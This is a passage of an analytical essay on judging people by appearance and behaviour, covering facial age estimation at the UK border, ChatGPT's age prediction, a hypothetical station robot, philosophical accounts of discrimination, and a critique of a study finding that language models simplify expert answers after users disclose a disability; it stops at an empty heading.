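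Lighthouse Reports infers that the software could mistake a 14-year-old girl for an adult. This is a reasonable inference because the software tends to overestimate teenagers' ages, though the average error alone doesn't support it, since an average error doesn't show whether the guesses were too high or too low. The results matter more because sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group among people whose age officials questioned in 2025.

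The officials couldn't fully test the software under the conditions it would face in use. They had first-encounter photographs of only about 500 people, and these were "routinely worse" than pictures of the same people taken months later. Stress and hard travel may also make people look older. Officials suspected this affected the estimates, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of the poor photographs.

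Lighthouse Reports also analyzed Cognitec's results in NIST's public tests. With a cutoff of 18, the software judged more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds to be adults in webcam pictures from border crossings, and more than a third in good office photographs. Across all the NIST photographs, it made this mistake with more than half of the 16-year-olds born in West Africa and less than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe. Europeans made up under 2% of the asylum seekers whose age was assessed in 2025. The software made the mistake more often with boys in the border pictures and with girls in the office ones. Cognitec replied that demographic bias affects every algorithm in the NIST test, and that its own bias is low for software of similar accuracy.

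A cutoff of 18 is harsher on children than the Home Office's "significantly over 18" rule would require, so the two-thirds figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast. A higher cutoff would prevent many children from being classified as adults, but it would widen the regional gap in relative terms. At 18, a West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classified as an adult, and at 24 more than ten times as likely. This is probably because only the largest overestimates exceed a high cutoff, and those are concentrated in the group whose ages the software estimates least accurately. The widening ratio is still a poor reason to reject a higher cutoff, because the software would misclassify fewer children in total. A stronger objection is that it would classify more adults as children.

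### The dispute over an "assistive" tool

In June 2026 Human Rights Watch and 62 other organizations sent the immigration minister an open letter calling for a halt. They objected to the software's accuracy and bias, and to the department's refusal to publish its test results or its assessments of the effects on equality and privacy. They argued that trauma, hunger and exposure can age a child's face, so software that wasn't trained on photographs of asylum-seeking children will misjudge their ages. But they also argued that collecting those photographs for training would be unlawful, because nobody could have obtained valid consent.

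The legal half of that argument is for courts to decide. The factual half is plausible but untested. Software trained on other people might still work tolerably well, and a published trial would show whether it does. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review its testing independently. *Email Shabana Mahmood*, a campaign page by Foxglove, the legal group that helped write the letter, says the department was still refusing to publish its impact assessments as of October.

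The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the software is an "assistive tool" that doesn't replace or overrule human judgment, and that when someone's age is uncertain, officers will always treat them as a child until further assessment.

This reply addresses the fear that a machine will decide alone, but not how the machine may affect an officer's uncertainty. If an officer is unsure about a 17-year-old and the screen shows 22, she may stop doubting and so no longer give the teenager the benefit of the doubt. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch uses the term "automation bias" for people's general tendency to trust a computer's answer over their own judgment. In its guide, the department promises officers "decision confidence", which is welcome only if the confidence is justified.

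The estimate is also less independent than it seems, because the two officers' guesses and the camera's are all based on the same face. If a bad journey has made the person look three years older, all three may be too high, and their agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is.

The software could still help. An officer who is sure she is facing an adult might reconsider if the estimate is 16. The EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation* describes a paper in which a coalition of children's and refugee groups accepts that the technology could assist initial decisions, but wants it to remain advisory and the benefit of the doubt to be kept. Under a stricter safeguard, a low estimate could move someone onto the children's track, but a high one could never take anyone off it. The Home Office's guide contains no such rule.

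The Home Office disbanded its advisory committee on age estimation days before it announced the plan, and the scientists on the committee had no say in it. Tim Cole, a medical statistician and former member, suspects that the department expected criticism. Another former member told Lighthouse Reports that nobody had consulted him.

Jha's objection would apply even if the software were accurate. The tool would be used for the first decision, before a social worker and usually before a lawyer is involved, and that decision determines which procedure the person goes through next.

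### ChatGPT's guess from behavior

ChatGPT predicts age from how people use their accounts rather than from a face or voice, so it doesn't strictly judge by appearance. But the process has the same steps, going from a cue to a category, then to an assumed need and an adjustment.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT on January 20, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone uses it, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. The software can place users in the version for teenagers, now named ChatGPT for Teens, even if they have said they are adults.

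That version reduces graphic violence; sexual, romantic or violent roleplay; risky viral challenges; and content that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming. The January announcement also listed depictions of self-harm. The account stays open and carries no advertisements. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer version.

Adults soon reported mistakes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who were placed in the teenage version, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use or questions on teenage topics might trigger the switch. Some of the people quoted objected less to the restrictions than to having to prove their age, and one threatened to cancel if OpenAI asked for a selfie. These anecdotes can't be used to estimate an error rate.

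OpenAI could report how many adults the software flags as teenagers and how many teenagers it misses, but neither figure is in its announcement or on its help page. Adults could make up a substantial share of flagged accounts even if the software is good. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and that the software catches 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It flags 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of the people in the restricted version are adults. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

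The software also keeps predicting a user's age until she verifies it. A new prediction can move an adult who has used the ordinary version for months into the teenage one, and she then gets an email and a prompt to verify her age.

### Who has to correct a wrong guess

In both systems the person whom the guess has wronged has to get it corrected. What that takes is very different.

| | Child judged an adult at the border | Adult judged a teenager by ChatGPT |
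|---|---|---|
| Route | A local authority's reassessment, or a court | A selfie or official ID, checked by an outside company |
| Time | Weeks to months | Short, according to OpenAI |
| What the person reveals | Life history, schooling, daily habits | A face, an ID document, or both |
| Meanwhile | Adult housing, possibly detention | Some topics and roleplay restricted |

The young person has no right of appeal against the initial decision at the border. He can ask a court for judicial review, which requires a lawyer, or ask a local authority to take him in as a child, though a charity often has to make that contact for him. The Helen Bamber Foundation, which works with refugees, wants border officials to notify children's services whenever they judge a possible child to be an adult, which would shift part of the burden from the young person to the officials.

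The 377 people still waiting for a reassessment in April 2026 had first had their age assessed at least three months earlier. Government policy limits the detention of unaccompanied children to 24 hours, but some young people in the French returns scheme spent weeks in detention before officials settled their age, according to Human Trafficking Search's *94 children mistakenly sent to detention under UK-France migration scheme*.

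Even a fuller assessment can go wrong. Doughty Street Chambers, a set of barristers, describes a young refugee whom a national board of social workers judged to be 19 in 2024, two years older than he said he was. The London council that had been looking after him ended its support, and he became homeless. He later won his case at the Upper Tribunal. The board had relied partly on a birth year he had given, so the mistake was not about his looks.

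The ChatGPT user has a far easier time if she has a passport and is willing to show it. OpenAI uses a company called Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI says it never receives them and gets only a date of birth or an age prediction. TechRadar had described the result as a yes or no, which would disclose less.

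A selfie contains no date of birth, so a check that uses only a selfie has to estimate age from the face. This turns the near case into a full case of judging by appearance. If the software flags an adult because of her habits and she also looks young, she may fail the selfie check and need a document. The commuter from the station could easily be in this position, though there are no measurements for people like her.

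In January OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always" have a fast, simple way to confirm their age, but the company's help page says that verification isn't available for every account. If a new prediction moves adults out of the ordinary version, they can verify their age at any time. Other adults have to check whether their settings offer verification, and those without the option have no quick remedy.

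### Whether to treat doubtful cases as children

The case for this rule depends on how bad each error is and on how likely it is that the person is a child. Let *p* be that probability, *M* the harm of missing a child and *F* the harm of wrongly flagging an adult. Treating the person as a child does less expected harm whenever

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If treating a child as an adult is five times as bad as treating an adult as a child, officers should treat a person as a child whenever the chance that they are one is more than one in six.

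The five-to-one weighting is an assumption, but it makes the border figures easier to interpret. If the reassessments are right, at least 17% of the people first judged to be adults were children, which already roughly meets the one-in-six bar. That average includes people who were plainly well over 18, so the chance must be higher for those near 18. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad would set the bar at one in two and could defend many of the same decisions.

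The two mistakes are not equally bad for the person concerned, since a child taken for an adult risks being locked up with adults. The strongest counterargument is that an adult taken for a child could pose a risk to the children housed with him, as POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes. That is a reason to reassess doubtful cases quickly and to be careful about where people stay in the meantime. It doesn't justify deciding on looks alone, since the rule is provisional and a local authority will look at the case again. The rule is defensible at the border, but it depends on whether officers feel doubt, and the overturned decisions suggest that they should often have felt more.

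Applying the rule at the border usually isn't paternalistic either. The young person says he is a child and asks for a child's protection, so an officer who gives him the benefit of the doubt is granting his request. The exceptions include children who, the Home Office notes, claim to be adults so that they can stay with friends.

In ChatGPT the rule overrides what the user says about herself. A forty-year-old novelist who wants help with a violent scene gets a milder answer because her account resembles a teenager's, and she hasn't consented to this. OpenAI would reply that losing a few features is a minor loss compared with the benefit of keeping a fifteen-year-old away from sexual roleplay. That seems right for a user who can verify her age in a few minutes. *F* is small for her, so even a fairly low probability that she is a minor justifies the restriction.

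It is larger for an adult who has no ID, whose account doesn't offer verification, or who has good reason not to send an image of her face to a company she has never heard of. For these users the default amounts to a lasting restriction, and the rule is hard to defend unless OpenAI gives them another way to lift it. Their number depends on the share of adults the software flags, which OpenAI hasn't published.

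## Whether looking old or disabled justifies assuming a need

The disputes at the border and in ChatGPT are about whether a guess about age is correct. In the station, the robot can correctly identify a passenger as blind or eighty and still wrongly assume that she needs help. Software also gets the category wrong, as the age-estimation tests showed, but even if it never did, we would still have to ask how much the category reveals about need and whether acting on it is fair to the passenger.

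### A thousand travelers

Suppose 1,000 travelers cross the station one morning and 50 of them look frail. Of those 50, 20% want help at that moment, perhaps with a suitcase or the ticket machine, compared with 4% of the other 950.

| | Want help now | Don't want help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look frail | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Don't look frail | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

Travelers who look frail are five times as likely as others to want help, so appearance is a useful cue. But a robot that approaches all 50 travelers who look frail bothers 40 who don't want help and misses 38 of the 48 travelers who do. It misses so many because the group that doesn't look frail is much larger. A better camera wouldn't change either number, because the robot has already correctly identified who looks frail.

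Whether the robot should approach the 50 anyway depends on how bad the two mistakes are. The rule for doubtful ages at the border, p > F / (F + M), applies here too, where *p* is the chance that a traveler wants help, *M* is the harm of leaving her without it and *F* is the harm of an unwanted approach. An approach is justified at 20% only if *M* is more than four times *F*, and at 4% only if *M* is more than 24 times *F*. So singling out frail-looking travelers makes sense only if the ratio of *M* to *F* is between 4 and 24. Below 4, the robot should wait for people to come to it, and above 24 it should approach everybody.

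Whether a 20% chance that someone needs help justifies approaching them depends on what the robot does when it arrives. A spoken offer bothers most people little, so the benefit to someone who needs help is plausibly more than four times the harm to someone who doesn't. Taking a blind woman by the elbow is more intrusive, and the same 20% chance may not justify it.

Averages also don't show who gets the unwanted approaches. All 40 go to people who look frail, and often to the same people. A frail-looking woman who commutes through the station twice a day, five days a week, 48 weeks a year would be approached 480 times a year, and within a few months *F* would no longer be small for her.

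Cues from the situation can identify who needs help better than cues from the body. Suppose the elevator to platform 4 breaks down, 30 of the 1,000 travelers stand in front of it for more than a minute, and 18 of them want help finding another way up. A robot that watches the elevator instead of people's posture reaches 18 of the 48 and bothers only 12. These numbers are also invented, but there is reason to expect the pattern, because standing in front of a broken elevator, unlike a stoop, is evidence of a current need.

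### What looks leave out

Soetemans and Jackson, in *The Influence of Accessibility on Perceptions of People with Disabilities*, cite an estimate that one in five Canadians over 15 has at least one disability. If the travelers resembled that population, about 200 of the 1,000 would be disabled. Even if all 50 who look frail were among them, the robot would not approach the other 150. Some of those might have another obvious sign, such as a white cane. Others would have none, since hearing loss, epilepsy, heart disease and dyslexia don't show in how a person crosses a hall. A passenger with dyslexia may find the timetable harder to use than the eighty-year-old man does.

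A visible disability can also distract from an invisible need. Most of the adults in the restricted-growth survey were regularly in pain, but an observer would see only that they were short. A robot that reacted to their height might offer to reach a ticket button for someone who mainly wanted to sit down.

Age is a loose guide to ability because people of the same age differ so much. Suppose age and walking speed had a fairly strong correlation of −0.5. Age would then account for a quarter of the variance in speed (0.5² = 0.25). If the spread is similar at every age, the standard deviation among people of the same age would be √0.75, or about 87%, of the standard deviation in the whole population. Learning that a man is eighty would therefore lower the estimate of his walking speed but make it only slightly less uncertain. The robot that hides a four-minute connection from him relies on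 that estimate as if it had measured his speed.

### How the setting affects the judgment

People's impressions of a disabled person's competence also depend on where they see that person. Soetemans and Jackson had 111 non-disabled psychology students read short descriptions of a wheelchair user, a blind person and a deaf person. The students rated how competent and warm each person seemed, and how much they pitied them, on seven-point scales. Each student was randomly assigned to one of three versions. In the accessible version, a blind pedestrian hears a tone when the light changes and crosses the street. In the inaccessible version, there is no tone and the pedestrian stays on the curb. In the neutral version, a blind person is waiting for a bus, with no mention of a barrier or an accommodation.

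Students rated all three people as more competent in the accessible version than in the inaccessible one. Ratings in the neutral version fell in between for the wheelchair user and the blind person, but were as high as in the accessible version for the deaf person.

The results for pity are weaker. Pity was highest in the inaccessible version for all three people, but the differences were not statistically significant for the blind person. The abstract reports less pity in accessible settings than in neutral ones, yet average pity was slightly higher in the accessible version for every disability (for the deaf person, 3.96 against 3.61).

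A more serious problem with the design is that the disabled person succeeds in every accessible version and gets stuck in every inaccessible one. The deaf student, for example, drops out of a course for lack of an interpreter. The student raters may therefore have been judging success rather than access. Separating the two would require a version in which the wheelchair user gets through the heavy door anyway. The experiment also measured reactions to a few written sentences, and participants had no chance to help or interfere.

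Still, both explanations are a problem for the robot. If engineers trained it on pictures that people had labeled "needs assistance", the labels would partly reflect the buildings in the pictures. If a blind woman looked lost because a departure board had no audio, the software would learn to associate that look with her cane rather than with the board.

Soetemans and Jackson explain the low expectations with the *stereotype content model*, a theory in social psychology that people judge a group's competence by its social status, and its warmth by whether it competes with their own group. People therefore like and pity low-status groups they don't see as rivals, such as disabled and elderly people, but doubt their ability. If the theory is right, people who think they have noticed a need are partly responding to the person's social status.

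### Judging people by their group

Better data could correct some of these mistakes. But even if the railway collects it and the robot's statistics become accurate, the woman with the cane may still object that the robot shouldn't judge her by her group.

Hinsch, writing on fairness and discrimination, gives a similar example from employment. If women leave leadership positions earlier on average, an employer may hesitate to promote an ambitious young woman who has never thought of leaving. Hinsch objects less to reasoning from probabilities than to using too little information, which makes the estimate unreliable and to some extent unfair.

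Judging people by apparent group membership isn't always wrong. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly (2018) imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store, sees someone in an official-looking uniform and expects help. The child knows only that this person appears to be an employee, and any other employee would have done as well. Any theory that implies she wronged the stranger is absurd. The station robot does the same when it looks for a uniform to find a member of staff.

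There is no clear line between statistical and individual evidence. Liu and Liang (2020) point out that a person's age and where he is standing are facts about him, even when others call them "purely statistical" evidence. An old man's stoop is as much a fact about him as his decision to stop in front of an elevator.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts this but defines the duty differently. He argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. A robot that considers only the cane doesn't treat the woman as an individual, and neither does one engineered to ignore it. The camera that detected the cane also recorded her brisk pace and straight path to platform 6, so the robot should use that information too. Lippert-Rasmussen adds that collecting information takes resources, which can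 justify acting on a generalization even though some people will get treatment they don't deserve.

The definition is awkward to apply to machines because it gives a railway that wants to treat the woman as an individual, in this sense, a reason to track her. The best evidence that she knows the station would be a record of her last hundred trips. The word "reasonably" has to be read as excluding such tracking, which requires a concern for privacy that is unrelated to accuracy.

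### Respect for a person's own choices

Benjamin Eidelson, a legal scholar and philosopher, bases the duty on autonomy instead. His *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* applies to American law a theory he had set out in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). He argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they can reflect and choose, and because their lives are partly of their own making. Physical separateness isn't enough, since rocks are separate too.

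Two requirements follow. The *character condition* requires anyone judging a person to give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. The *agency condition*, which Eidelson mentions only briefly in this article, requires predictions about her choices to leave room for her to choose otherwise. Both conditions allow the use of statistics, but it is wrong to let a group trait displace the evidence of a person's own choices.

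The agency condition explains particularly well why hiding the four-minute connection is wrong. The robot predicts that the old man would not choose the connection, and hiding it prevents him from proving the prediction wrong. If the robot had made the same prediction but listed the connection anyway, he could have taken it. Steering the woman by the elbow has the same defect as hiding the connection.

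Eidelson also argues that respect sometimes requires attention to a group trait. His example is a graduate school that takes an applicant's close contacts with professors as a sign of initiative. Professors respond more readily to white men who seek such contacts, so a committee that ignores race and gender will underrate the initiative of everyone else. Similarly, software that didn't know a passenger was blind might take her slow search for the platform as a sign of confusion, even though finding it in a station without spoken announcements shows skill.

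His account fits the station less well in two ways. First, the character condition bears mainly on guesses about what a passenger chooses, such as whether she wants help. She did not choose whether she can read the departure board, so a guess about her eyesight implies little about her character. Second, the condition is easy for a robot to meet when it has little information. A half-minute encounter provides hardly any evidence of someone's choices, so a robot with a poor camera could meet the standard more easily than one with a good camera.

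Beeghly thinks that Eidelson's and Lippert-Rasmussen's accounts both avoid the absurd conclusion about the lost child, but that neither fully explains why stereotyping is wrong. She would keep the complaint that stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals, but give it a smaller role.

### Treatment that demeans

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues, roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes her view, that treating someone differently because of a trait is wrong when it demeans her. People have used some traits to deny others equal standing. Because of that history, treating someone differently on account of such a trait can express that she is a lesser person. If the person who does so also has power over her, the treatment demeans her. Whether it is wrong doesn't depend on the accuracy of the judgment about her, respect for her choices,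 the other person's intent, or whether she felt hurt.

A robot has no intentions to examine, but we can still ask whether the way it treats people puts some of them in a lower rank. Suppose a ticket robot spoke to every passenger with a three-syllable surname as if they were a child. That would be odd, but it wouldn't rank them below anyone else. Speaking that way to everyone in a wheelchair would, because people have long talked to disabled adults as if they were children. The robot also has power over passengers as long as it controls the tickets. But a larger typeface doesn't seem to imply a lower rank, and offering an old man a seat is a conventional courtesy, even if he would rather stand.

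Hellman's requirement of power is open to question. The encyclopedia entry describes a male student who keeps a woman out of a study group because of her sex. He seems to demean her even though neither has power over the other. Under the requirement, a station robot that only gave directions passengers were free to ignore would not count as demeaning them, even if it used the nursery voice.

Another objection is that social meaning may not matter in itself. A tourist who innocently uses an insulting word in a foreign language has expressed disrespect by local convention, but if nobody is hurt and he couldn't have known, it is unclear that he has done anything wrong. Social meaning would then matter only because of the harm it does or because the speaker should have known better. This makes little practical difference for the station, because the railway's engineers, unlike the tourist, could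 learn from any disabled passenger how the voice sounds.

The entry also describes a view, associated with Lippert-Rasmussen, that many small acts of discrimination together worsen the position of people who are already badly off. Critics reply that one person's contribution may be too small to make that person responsible. This reply is more convincing for a single rude clerk than for a company whose software runs in every station in the country.

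Sophia Moreau, another philosopher the entry discusses, thinks discrimination can wrong people in several ways, including by taking away their freedom to make decisions without having to treat one of their traits as a drawback. A woman who walks around to the side entrance every morning to avoid the robot has lost some of this freedom, even if the robot has never touched her.

### Whether the guess itself can wrong someone

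So far the robot has acted, by speaking, steering, or withholding a train. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu argues that people can wrong others merely by what they believe about them. Her main example is Spencer, a waiter who has read that black diners tip less on average and concludes that a particular black diner will tip badly. Basu asks readers to grant that Spencer seems to wrong the diner, then argues that the usual explanations can't fully account for the apparent wrong.

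1. Spencer's actions can't be the whole explanation. Basu compares him to a security guard who believes that a customer has stolen her purse but dislikes his employer too much to stop her. He treats her exactly as he would have otherwise, and Basu thinks he has still wronged her.
2. The biases behind the belief can't be the whole explanation either. Some philosophers deny that beliefs can wrong anyone because people can't control what they believe. But people have even less control over their hidden biases.
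3. Error and ill will are also insufficient. Basu grants Spencer that his belief fits the evidence and that he bears nobody a grudge.

The remaining possibility is that the belief itself is morally wrong. Some people insist that nobody can do wrong without voluntary control, but Basu replies that this principle is less obvious than the wrong in Spencer's case.

As Basu acknowledges, the argument won't persuade a reader who doesn't think Spencer has wronged anyone. Her cases are about race, and she leaves open which beliefs wrong people. Believing that a woman probably wants help is also kinder than believing she stole a purse, though it may still wrong her. According to *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs*, which mentions disability among its examples of stereotypes, a belief doesn't have to be false or negative to wrong someone. *There Is No Such Thing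 As Doxastic Wrongdoing* denies that beliefs can wrong people at all, and insists on separating a belief from everything else that might be objectionable in such examples. If we set aside how the guard came to suspect this customer and how he looks at her now, it is hard to be confident that any wrong remains.

It is also doubtful that the robot believes anything, since a stored figure of 20% is not obviously a belief. But if the software labels the woman's picture "vulnerable" on a guard's screen, the guard may well come to believe that she is, and Basu's argument would apply to him.

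### Whether higher stakes demand more evidence

A related idea is *moral encroachment*. Basu (2019) argues in *Radical moral encroachment* that the amount of evidence needed to justify a belief can rise with the moral stakes. Basu has also argued that this is separate from the claim that beliefs can wrong people, and that it is best to accept both.

Suppose 90% of the suitcases standing alone near the ticket hall have an owner within ten meters, and 90% of passengers with white canes who pause there want directions. On this view, the figure might justify believing that a particular suitcase has an owner nearby, but not that a particular woman with a white cane wants directions. The philosopher Mark Schroeder explains the difference with a case about race, in which falsely believing that a black man at a club is a member of staff diminishes him in a way that adds to past injustice. Falsely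 believing that a blind woman is lost might do something similar, since strangers have made the same assumption about her many times before.

The opposing view, *evidentialism*, holds that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner defends it against these arguments without committing herself to it. Her central thought is that "tracking the truth accurately cannot be morally wrong". When a belief about someone's group seems wrong, she expects to find an ordinary mistake in the reasoning.

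One such mistake is to drop the word "probably". If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, the evidence supports believing that the dead bird was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. Likewise, the 90% figure supports only the belief that she probably wants directions. This doesn't fully answer Basu's side, since some philosophers think that even a belief about what is likely can wrong a person.

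Another mistake is to judge a person by the wrong group. Schroeder's remark refers to a real case. John Hope Franklin, a black historian, was hosting a party at his Washington club when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to get her coat. Nearly all the attendants were black and few members were, but the attendants also wore uniforms. Franklin did not, and he was eighty years old. The woman's belief went against the evidence in front of her, and Gardiner argues that no special moral standard is needed to see that it was unjustified. A robot makes the same mistake if it assumes that someone needs help because they have a cane and ignores their confident stride.

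Gardiner also argues against moral encroachment itself, on the grounds that it can require inconsistent beliefs. She imagines a teacher who believes that half his class will do better than average but declines to believe that anyone will do worse. The same problem arises with the thousand travelers, 4.8% of whom want help. Anyone who accepts that the rate is below average, at 4%, among those who don't look frail must also accept that it is above average among those who do, even if that belief is unflattering. *Morality Does Not Encroach* likewise argues that a complete harmony between what morality and evidence demand of belief is implausible.

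Gardiner's diagnosis seems the better one for most of what the station robot does. In the invented example, four out of five frail-looking travelers don't want help, so we can reject the assumption that they do without a theory about moral stakes. The dispute is harder to settle when the statistics strongly support the assumption, as with the passengers who pause near the ticket hall. Gardiner would then ask what other views accompany the belief. Two people may both think that a blind passenger probably wants directions. If one also thinks that the railway should have installed announcements, and the other thinks that blind people shouldn't travel alone, only the second person's outlook is insulting.

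### A silent guess and a guess acted on

The views differ on the woman with the cane. In the middle column of the table, the software estimates that she probably wants help but doesn't act on that estimate. In the last column, the robot takes her by the elbow because of it.

| View | Silent guess | Guess acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Eidelson | Acceptable if it gives weight to available evidence of her own choices | Wrong, because it leaves her no room to choose |
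| Hellman | Demeans nobody, since it expresses nothing to anyone | Wrong if it conveys that she is a lesser person |
| Lippert-Rasmussen | Acceptable if it uses all information reasonably available | Depends largely on the harm, including harm that builds up |
| Basu | Might wrong her even if accurate, if it amounts to a belief | Can add a second wrong to the first |
| Moral encroachment | May need more evidence than a guess about a suitcase | Rests on a belief that may be unjustified |
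| Gardiner | Wrongs nobody if the evidence supports it | Needs a justification beyond the evidence |

None of these views defends taking her by the elbow merely because she carries a cane. They disagree about the estimate, which affects what engineers should let the software keep. A number that exists for half a minute and influences nothing is close to a silent guess, but if the software saves a label in a log file, someone can act on it next month, when the woman is in another station and wants something else.

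Gardiner suggests that beliefs based on such weak evidence should be tentative and easy to give up. In software, this would mean lowering the estimate as soon as the woman walks past the robot without slowing down, and deleting it when she leaves. Someone persuaded by Basu would have a reason not to show the guard the estimate at all.

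## How AI answers change when a user is known to be disabled

A label such as "blind" in a log file matters only if it changes how people or software treat the person. Researchers can test this in language models, the software behind chatbots, by asking the same question with and without a statement that the user is disabled and comparing the answers.

These tests tell the model about the disability in words, so they do not measure what a system infers from someone's looks. In the station example, they cover only what the robot does after it has classified the woman with the cane as blind. A model might treat a camera's label differently from a user's own statement, and the tests did not compare the two.

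### Expert questions with and without a disclosure

In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call "epistemic infantilization", where a model gives a less technical answer after the user mentions a disability. They assembled 500 expert questions, 50 in each of ten fields. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered every question with no disclosure (the control) and again after each of 26 disclosures. Pairing each answer given after a disclosure with its control produced 65,000 pairs.

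Ten of the disclosures are single sentences placed before the question, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." The other 16 are earlier requests in the same conversation. For example, a user might get help with a screen reader and then ask about a physics problem. Users don't ask for a simpler answer in any of the single sentences, but those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia come closer in a few of the earlier requests, where they ask for literal instructions, small steps or easier reading. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore treat sensory and motor disabilities as the cleaner test, since using a wheelchair is no reason to get a simpler physics explanation.

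One of the questions asks for a derivation of the Black-Scholes equation, which finance uses to price stock options. Without a disclosure, the model combines an option and some of the stock into a portfolio, applies a rule of stochastic calculus called Itô's lemma, cancels the random term and arrives at

∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² + rS ∂V/∂S − rV = 0

where V is the option's value, S the stock price, σ its volatility, r the interest rate and t time. It then gives the formula for the price of a call option.

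The other answer follows a request for help with JAWS, a screen reader for blind people. It describes "a framework for figuring out how much an option should cost", compares an option to an insurance policy, and contains no equations. It ends with an offer to go through the mathematics, which the user had already asked for.

Other answers hardly changed. A user who can't type for long asked for help with voice-dictation software, then asked how ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure. The answer explained the same mechanism and used the same technical terms as the control answer.

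### The content-loss score

To measure such differences across all the pairs, Upadhyay and colleagues built a score they call EARS, for Epistemic Accessibility Response Score. It runs from 0 (no measured loss) to 1:

EARS = 0.45 N + 0.30 C + 0.15 J + 0.10 R

- N is the loss of mathematical notation. The software counts equations, formatting commands for mathematics, Greek letters and units, gives equations the most weight, and divides by the number of words.
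- C is the loss of coverage, the weighted share of technically rigorous sentences in the control that have no close match in the other answer. A small language model judges how similar two sentences are.
- J is the loss of specialist terms.
- R is the loss of connecting words such as "therefore" and "hence".

N, J and R each equal max(0, 1 − d/c), where c is the density of the relevant feature in the control and d is its density after the disclosure. For example, the loss is 0.5 if notation becomes half as dense and 0 if it becomes denser.

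The mean score was 0.340, with a 95% interval of 0.301 to 0.387. A separate tone index, which covers analogies, phrases like "simply put" and unrequested offers to adjust the level, averaged only 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first column of figures below gives the mean score for each field. The second leaves out notation and rescales the other three parts, using the averages in the paper's supplement.

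| Field | Full score | Without notation |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Mathematics | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Art | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Computer science | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Finance | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sociology | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Sports | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Geography | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Medicine | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Physics ranks first only because of its notation, and drops to seventh when notation is excluded. The formula partly produces this ranking because it sets a loss to zero when the control answer has too little of a feature to begin with, such as equations in an answer about geography.

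The published coverage figures are also inconsistent. The main results give an average coverage loss of 0.695, but in the breakdown by field only art is that high, and the ten fields average 0.43.

### What two ordinary answers would score

A mean of 0.340 is hard to interpret without knowing what the score would be if the disclosure had no effect. That baseline would be above zero, because the models' wording is partly random and the score counts losses but not gains.

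The average notation loss can be positive even when disclosure changes nothing. Suppose a model's answers contain either 8 or 4 units of notation per hundred words, each half the time, whatever the user has disclosed. In a quarter of the pairs, the control has 8 and the answer after disclosure has 4, a loss of 0.5. In another quarter, the reverse happens, and the gain counts as zero. The remaining pairs are equal, so the average loss is 0.125.

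Coverage has the same problem. If the control makes ten rigorous points and a second answer replaces three of them with three equally good ones, the loss is 0.3. Coverage is also a single comparison of one answer with the other, so there is no second comparison to cancel out weaknesses in the sentence matching, although Upadhyay and colleagues argue that these largely cancel out because the same software processes both answers.

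The researchers could have corrected for this by having each model answer the plain question twice, scoring the second answer against the first, and subtracting that baseline. This would have taken 2,500 more answers. In the supplement, they vary the weights, the matching threshold and the parts of the score, but they never compare two answers to an identical prompt. Their blood-pressure pair, presented as an example of almost no loss, still gets 0.04 on an index that combines content and tone, but one hand-picked pair can't establish the baseline.

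The researchers generated one answer per condition. They acknowledge that this mixes the effect of disclosure with random variation, which they expect averaging to reduce. Averaging helps when errors go in both directions, but here random variation can only raise the score. The average can therefore be above zero even if disclosure has no effect, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of one.

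Content loss was almost the same when users disclosed cognitive disabilities as when they disclosed sensory or motor ones, and the difference of 0.013 could easily be chance. This could mean that the models simplify at any mention of disability, but the two groups would also score about the same if most of the score were random variation.

Two other findings are better evidence that disclosure matters. The first uses a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length. Its score can rise or fall, so random differences cancel out. Answers after a disclosure were easier to read by an average of 0.86 of a US school grade, with an interval of 0.53 to 1.21. Some of this difference could come from having any earlier conversation, since the controls had none. A fairer control for the JAWS request would be a request unrelated to disability, such as one about printer settings.

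The second is a test in which 100 raters made 300 comparisons without knowing which answer followed a disclosure. They judged which answer gave better access to the knowledge requested, and chose the control in 82.4% of trials and the answer that followed a disclosure in 3.6%, with no preference in 14.0%. If the answers had differed only by random variation, the raters' preferences would have split about evenly, unless the researchers had picked pairs with high loss scores. They don't report how they chose the pairs.

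Disclosing a disability probably does lead these models to simplify their answers, but we can't tell by how much until someone runs the missing baseline. The 0.340 figure does not mean that disabled users lose a third of the content.

### Format and content

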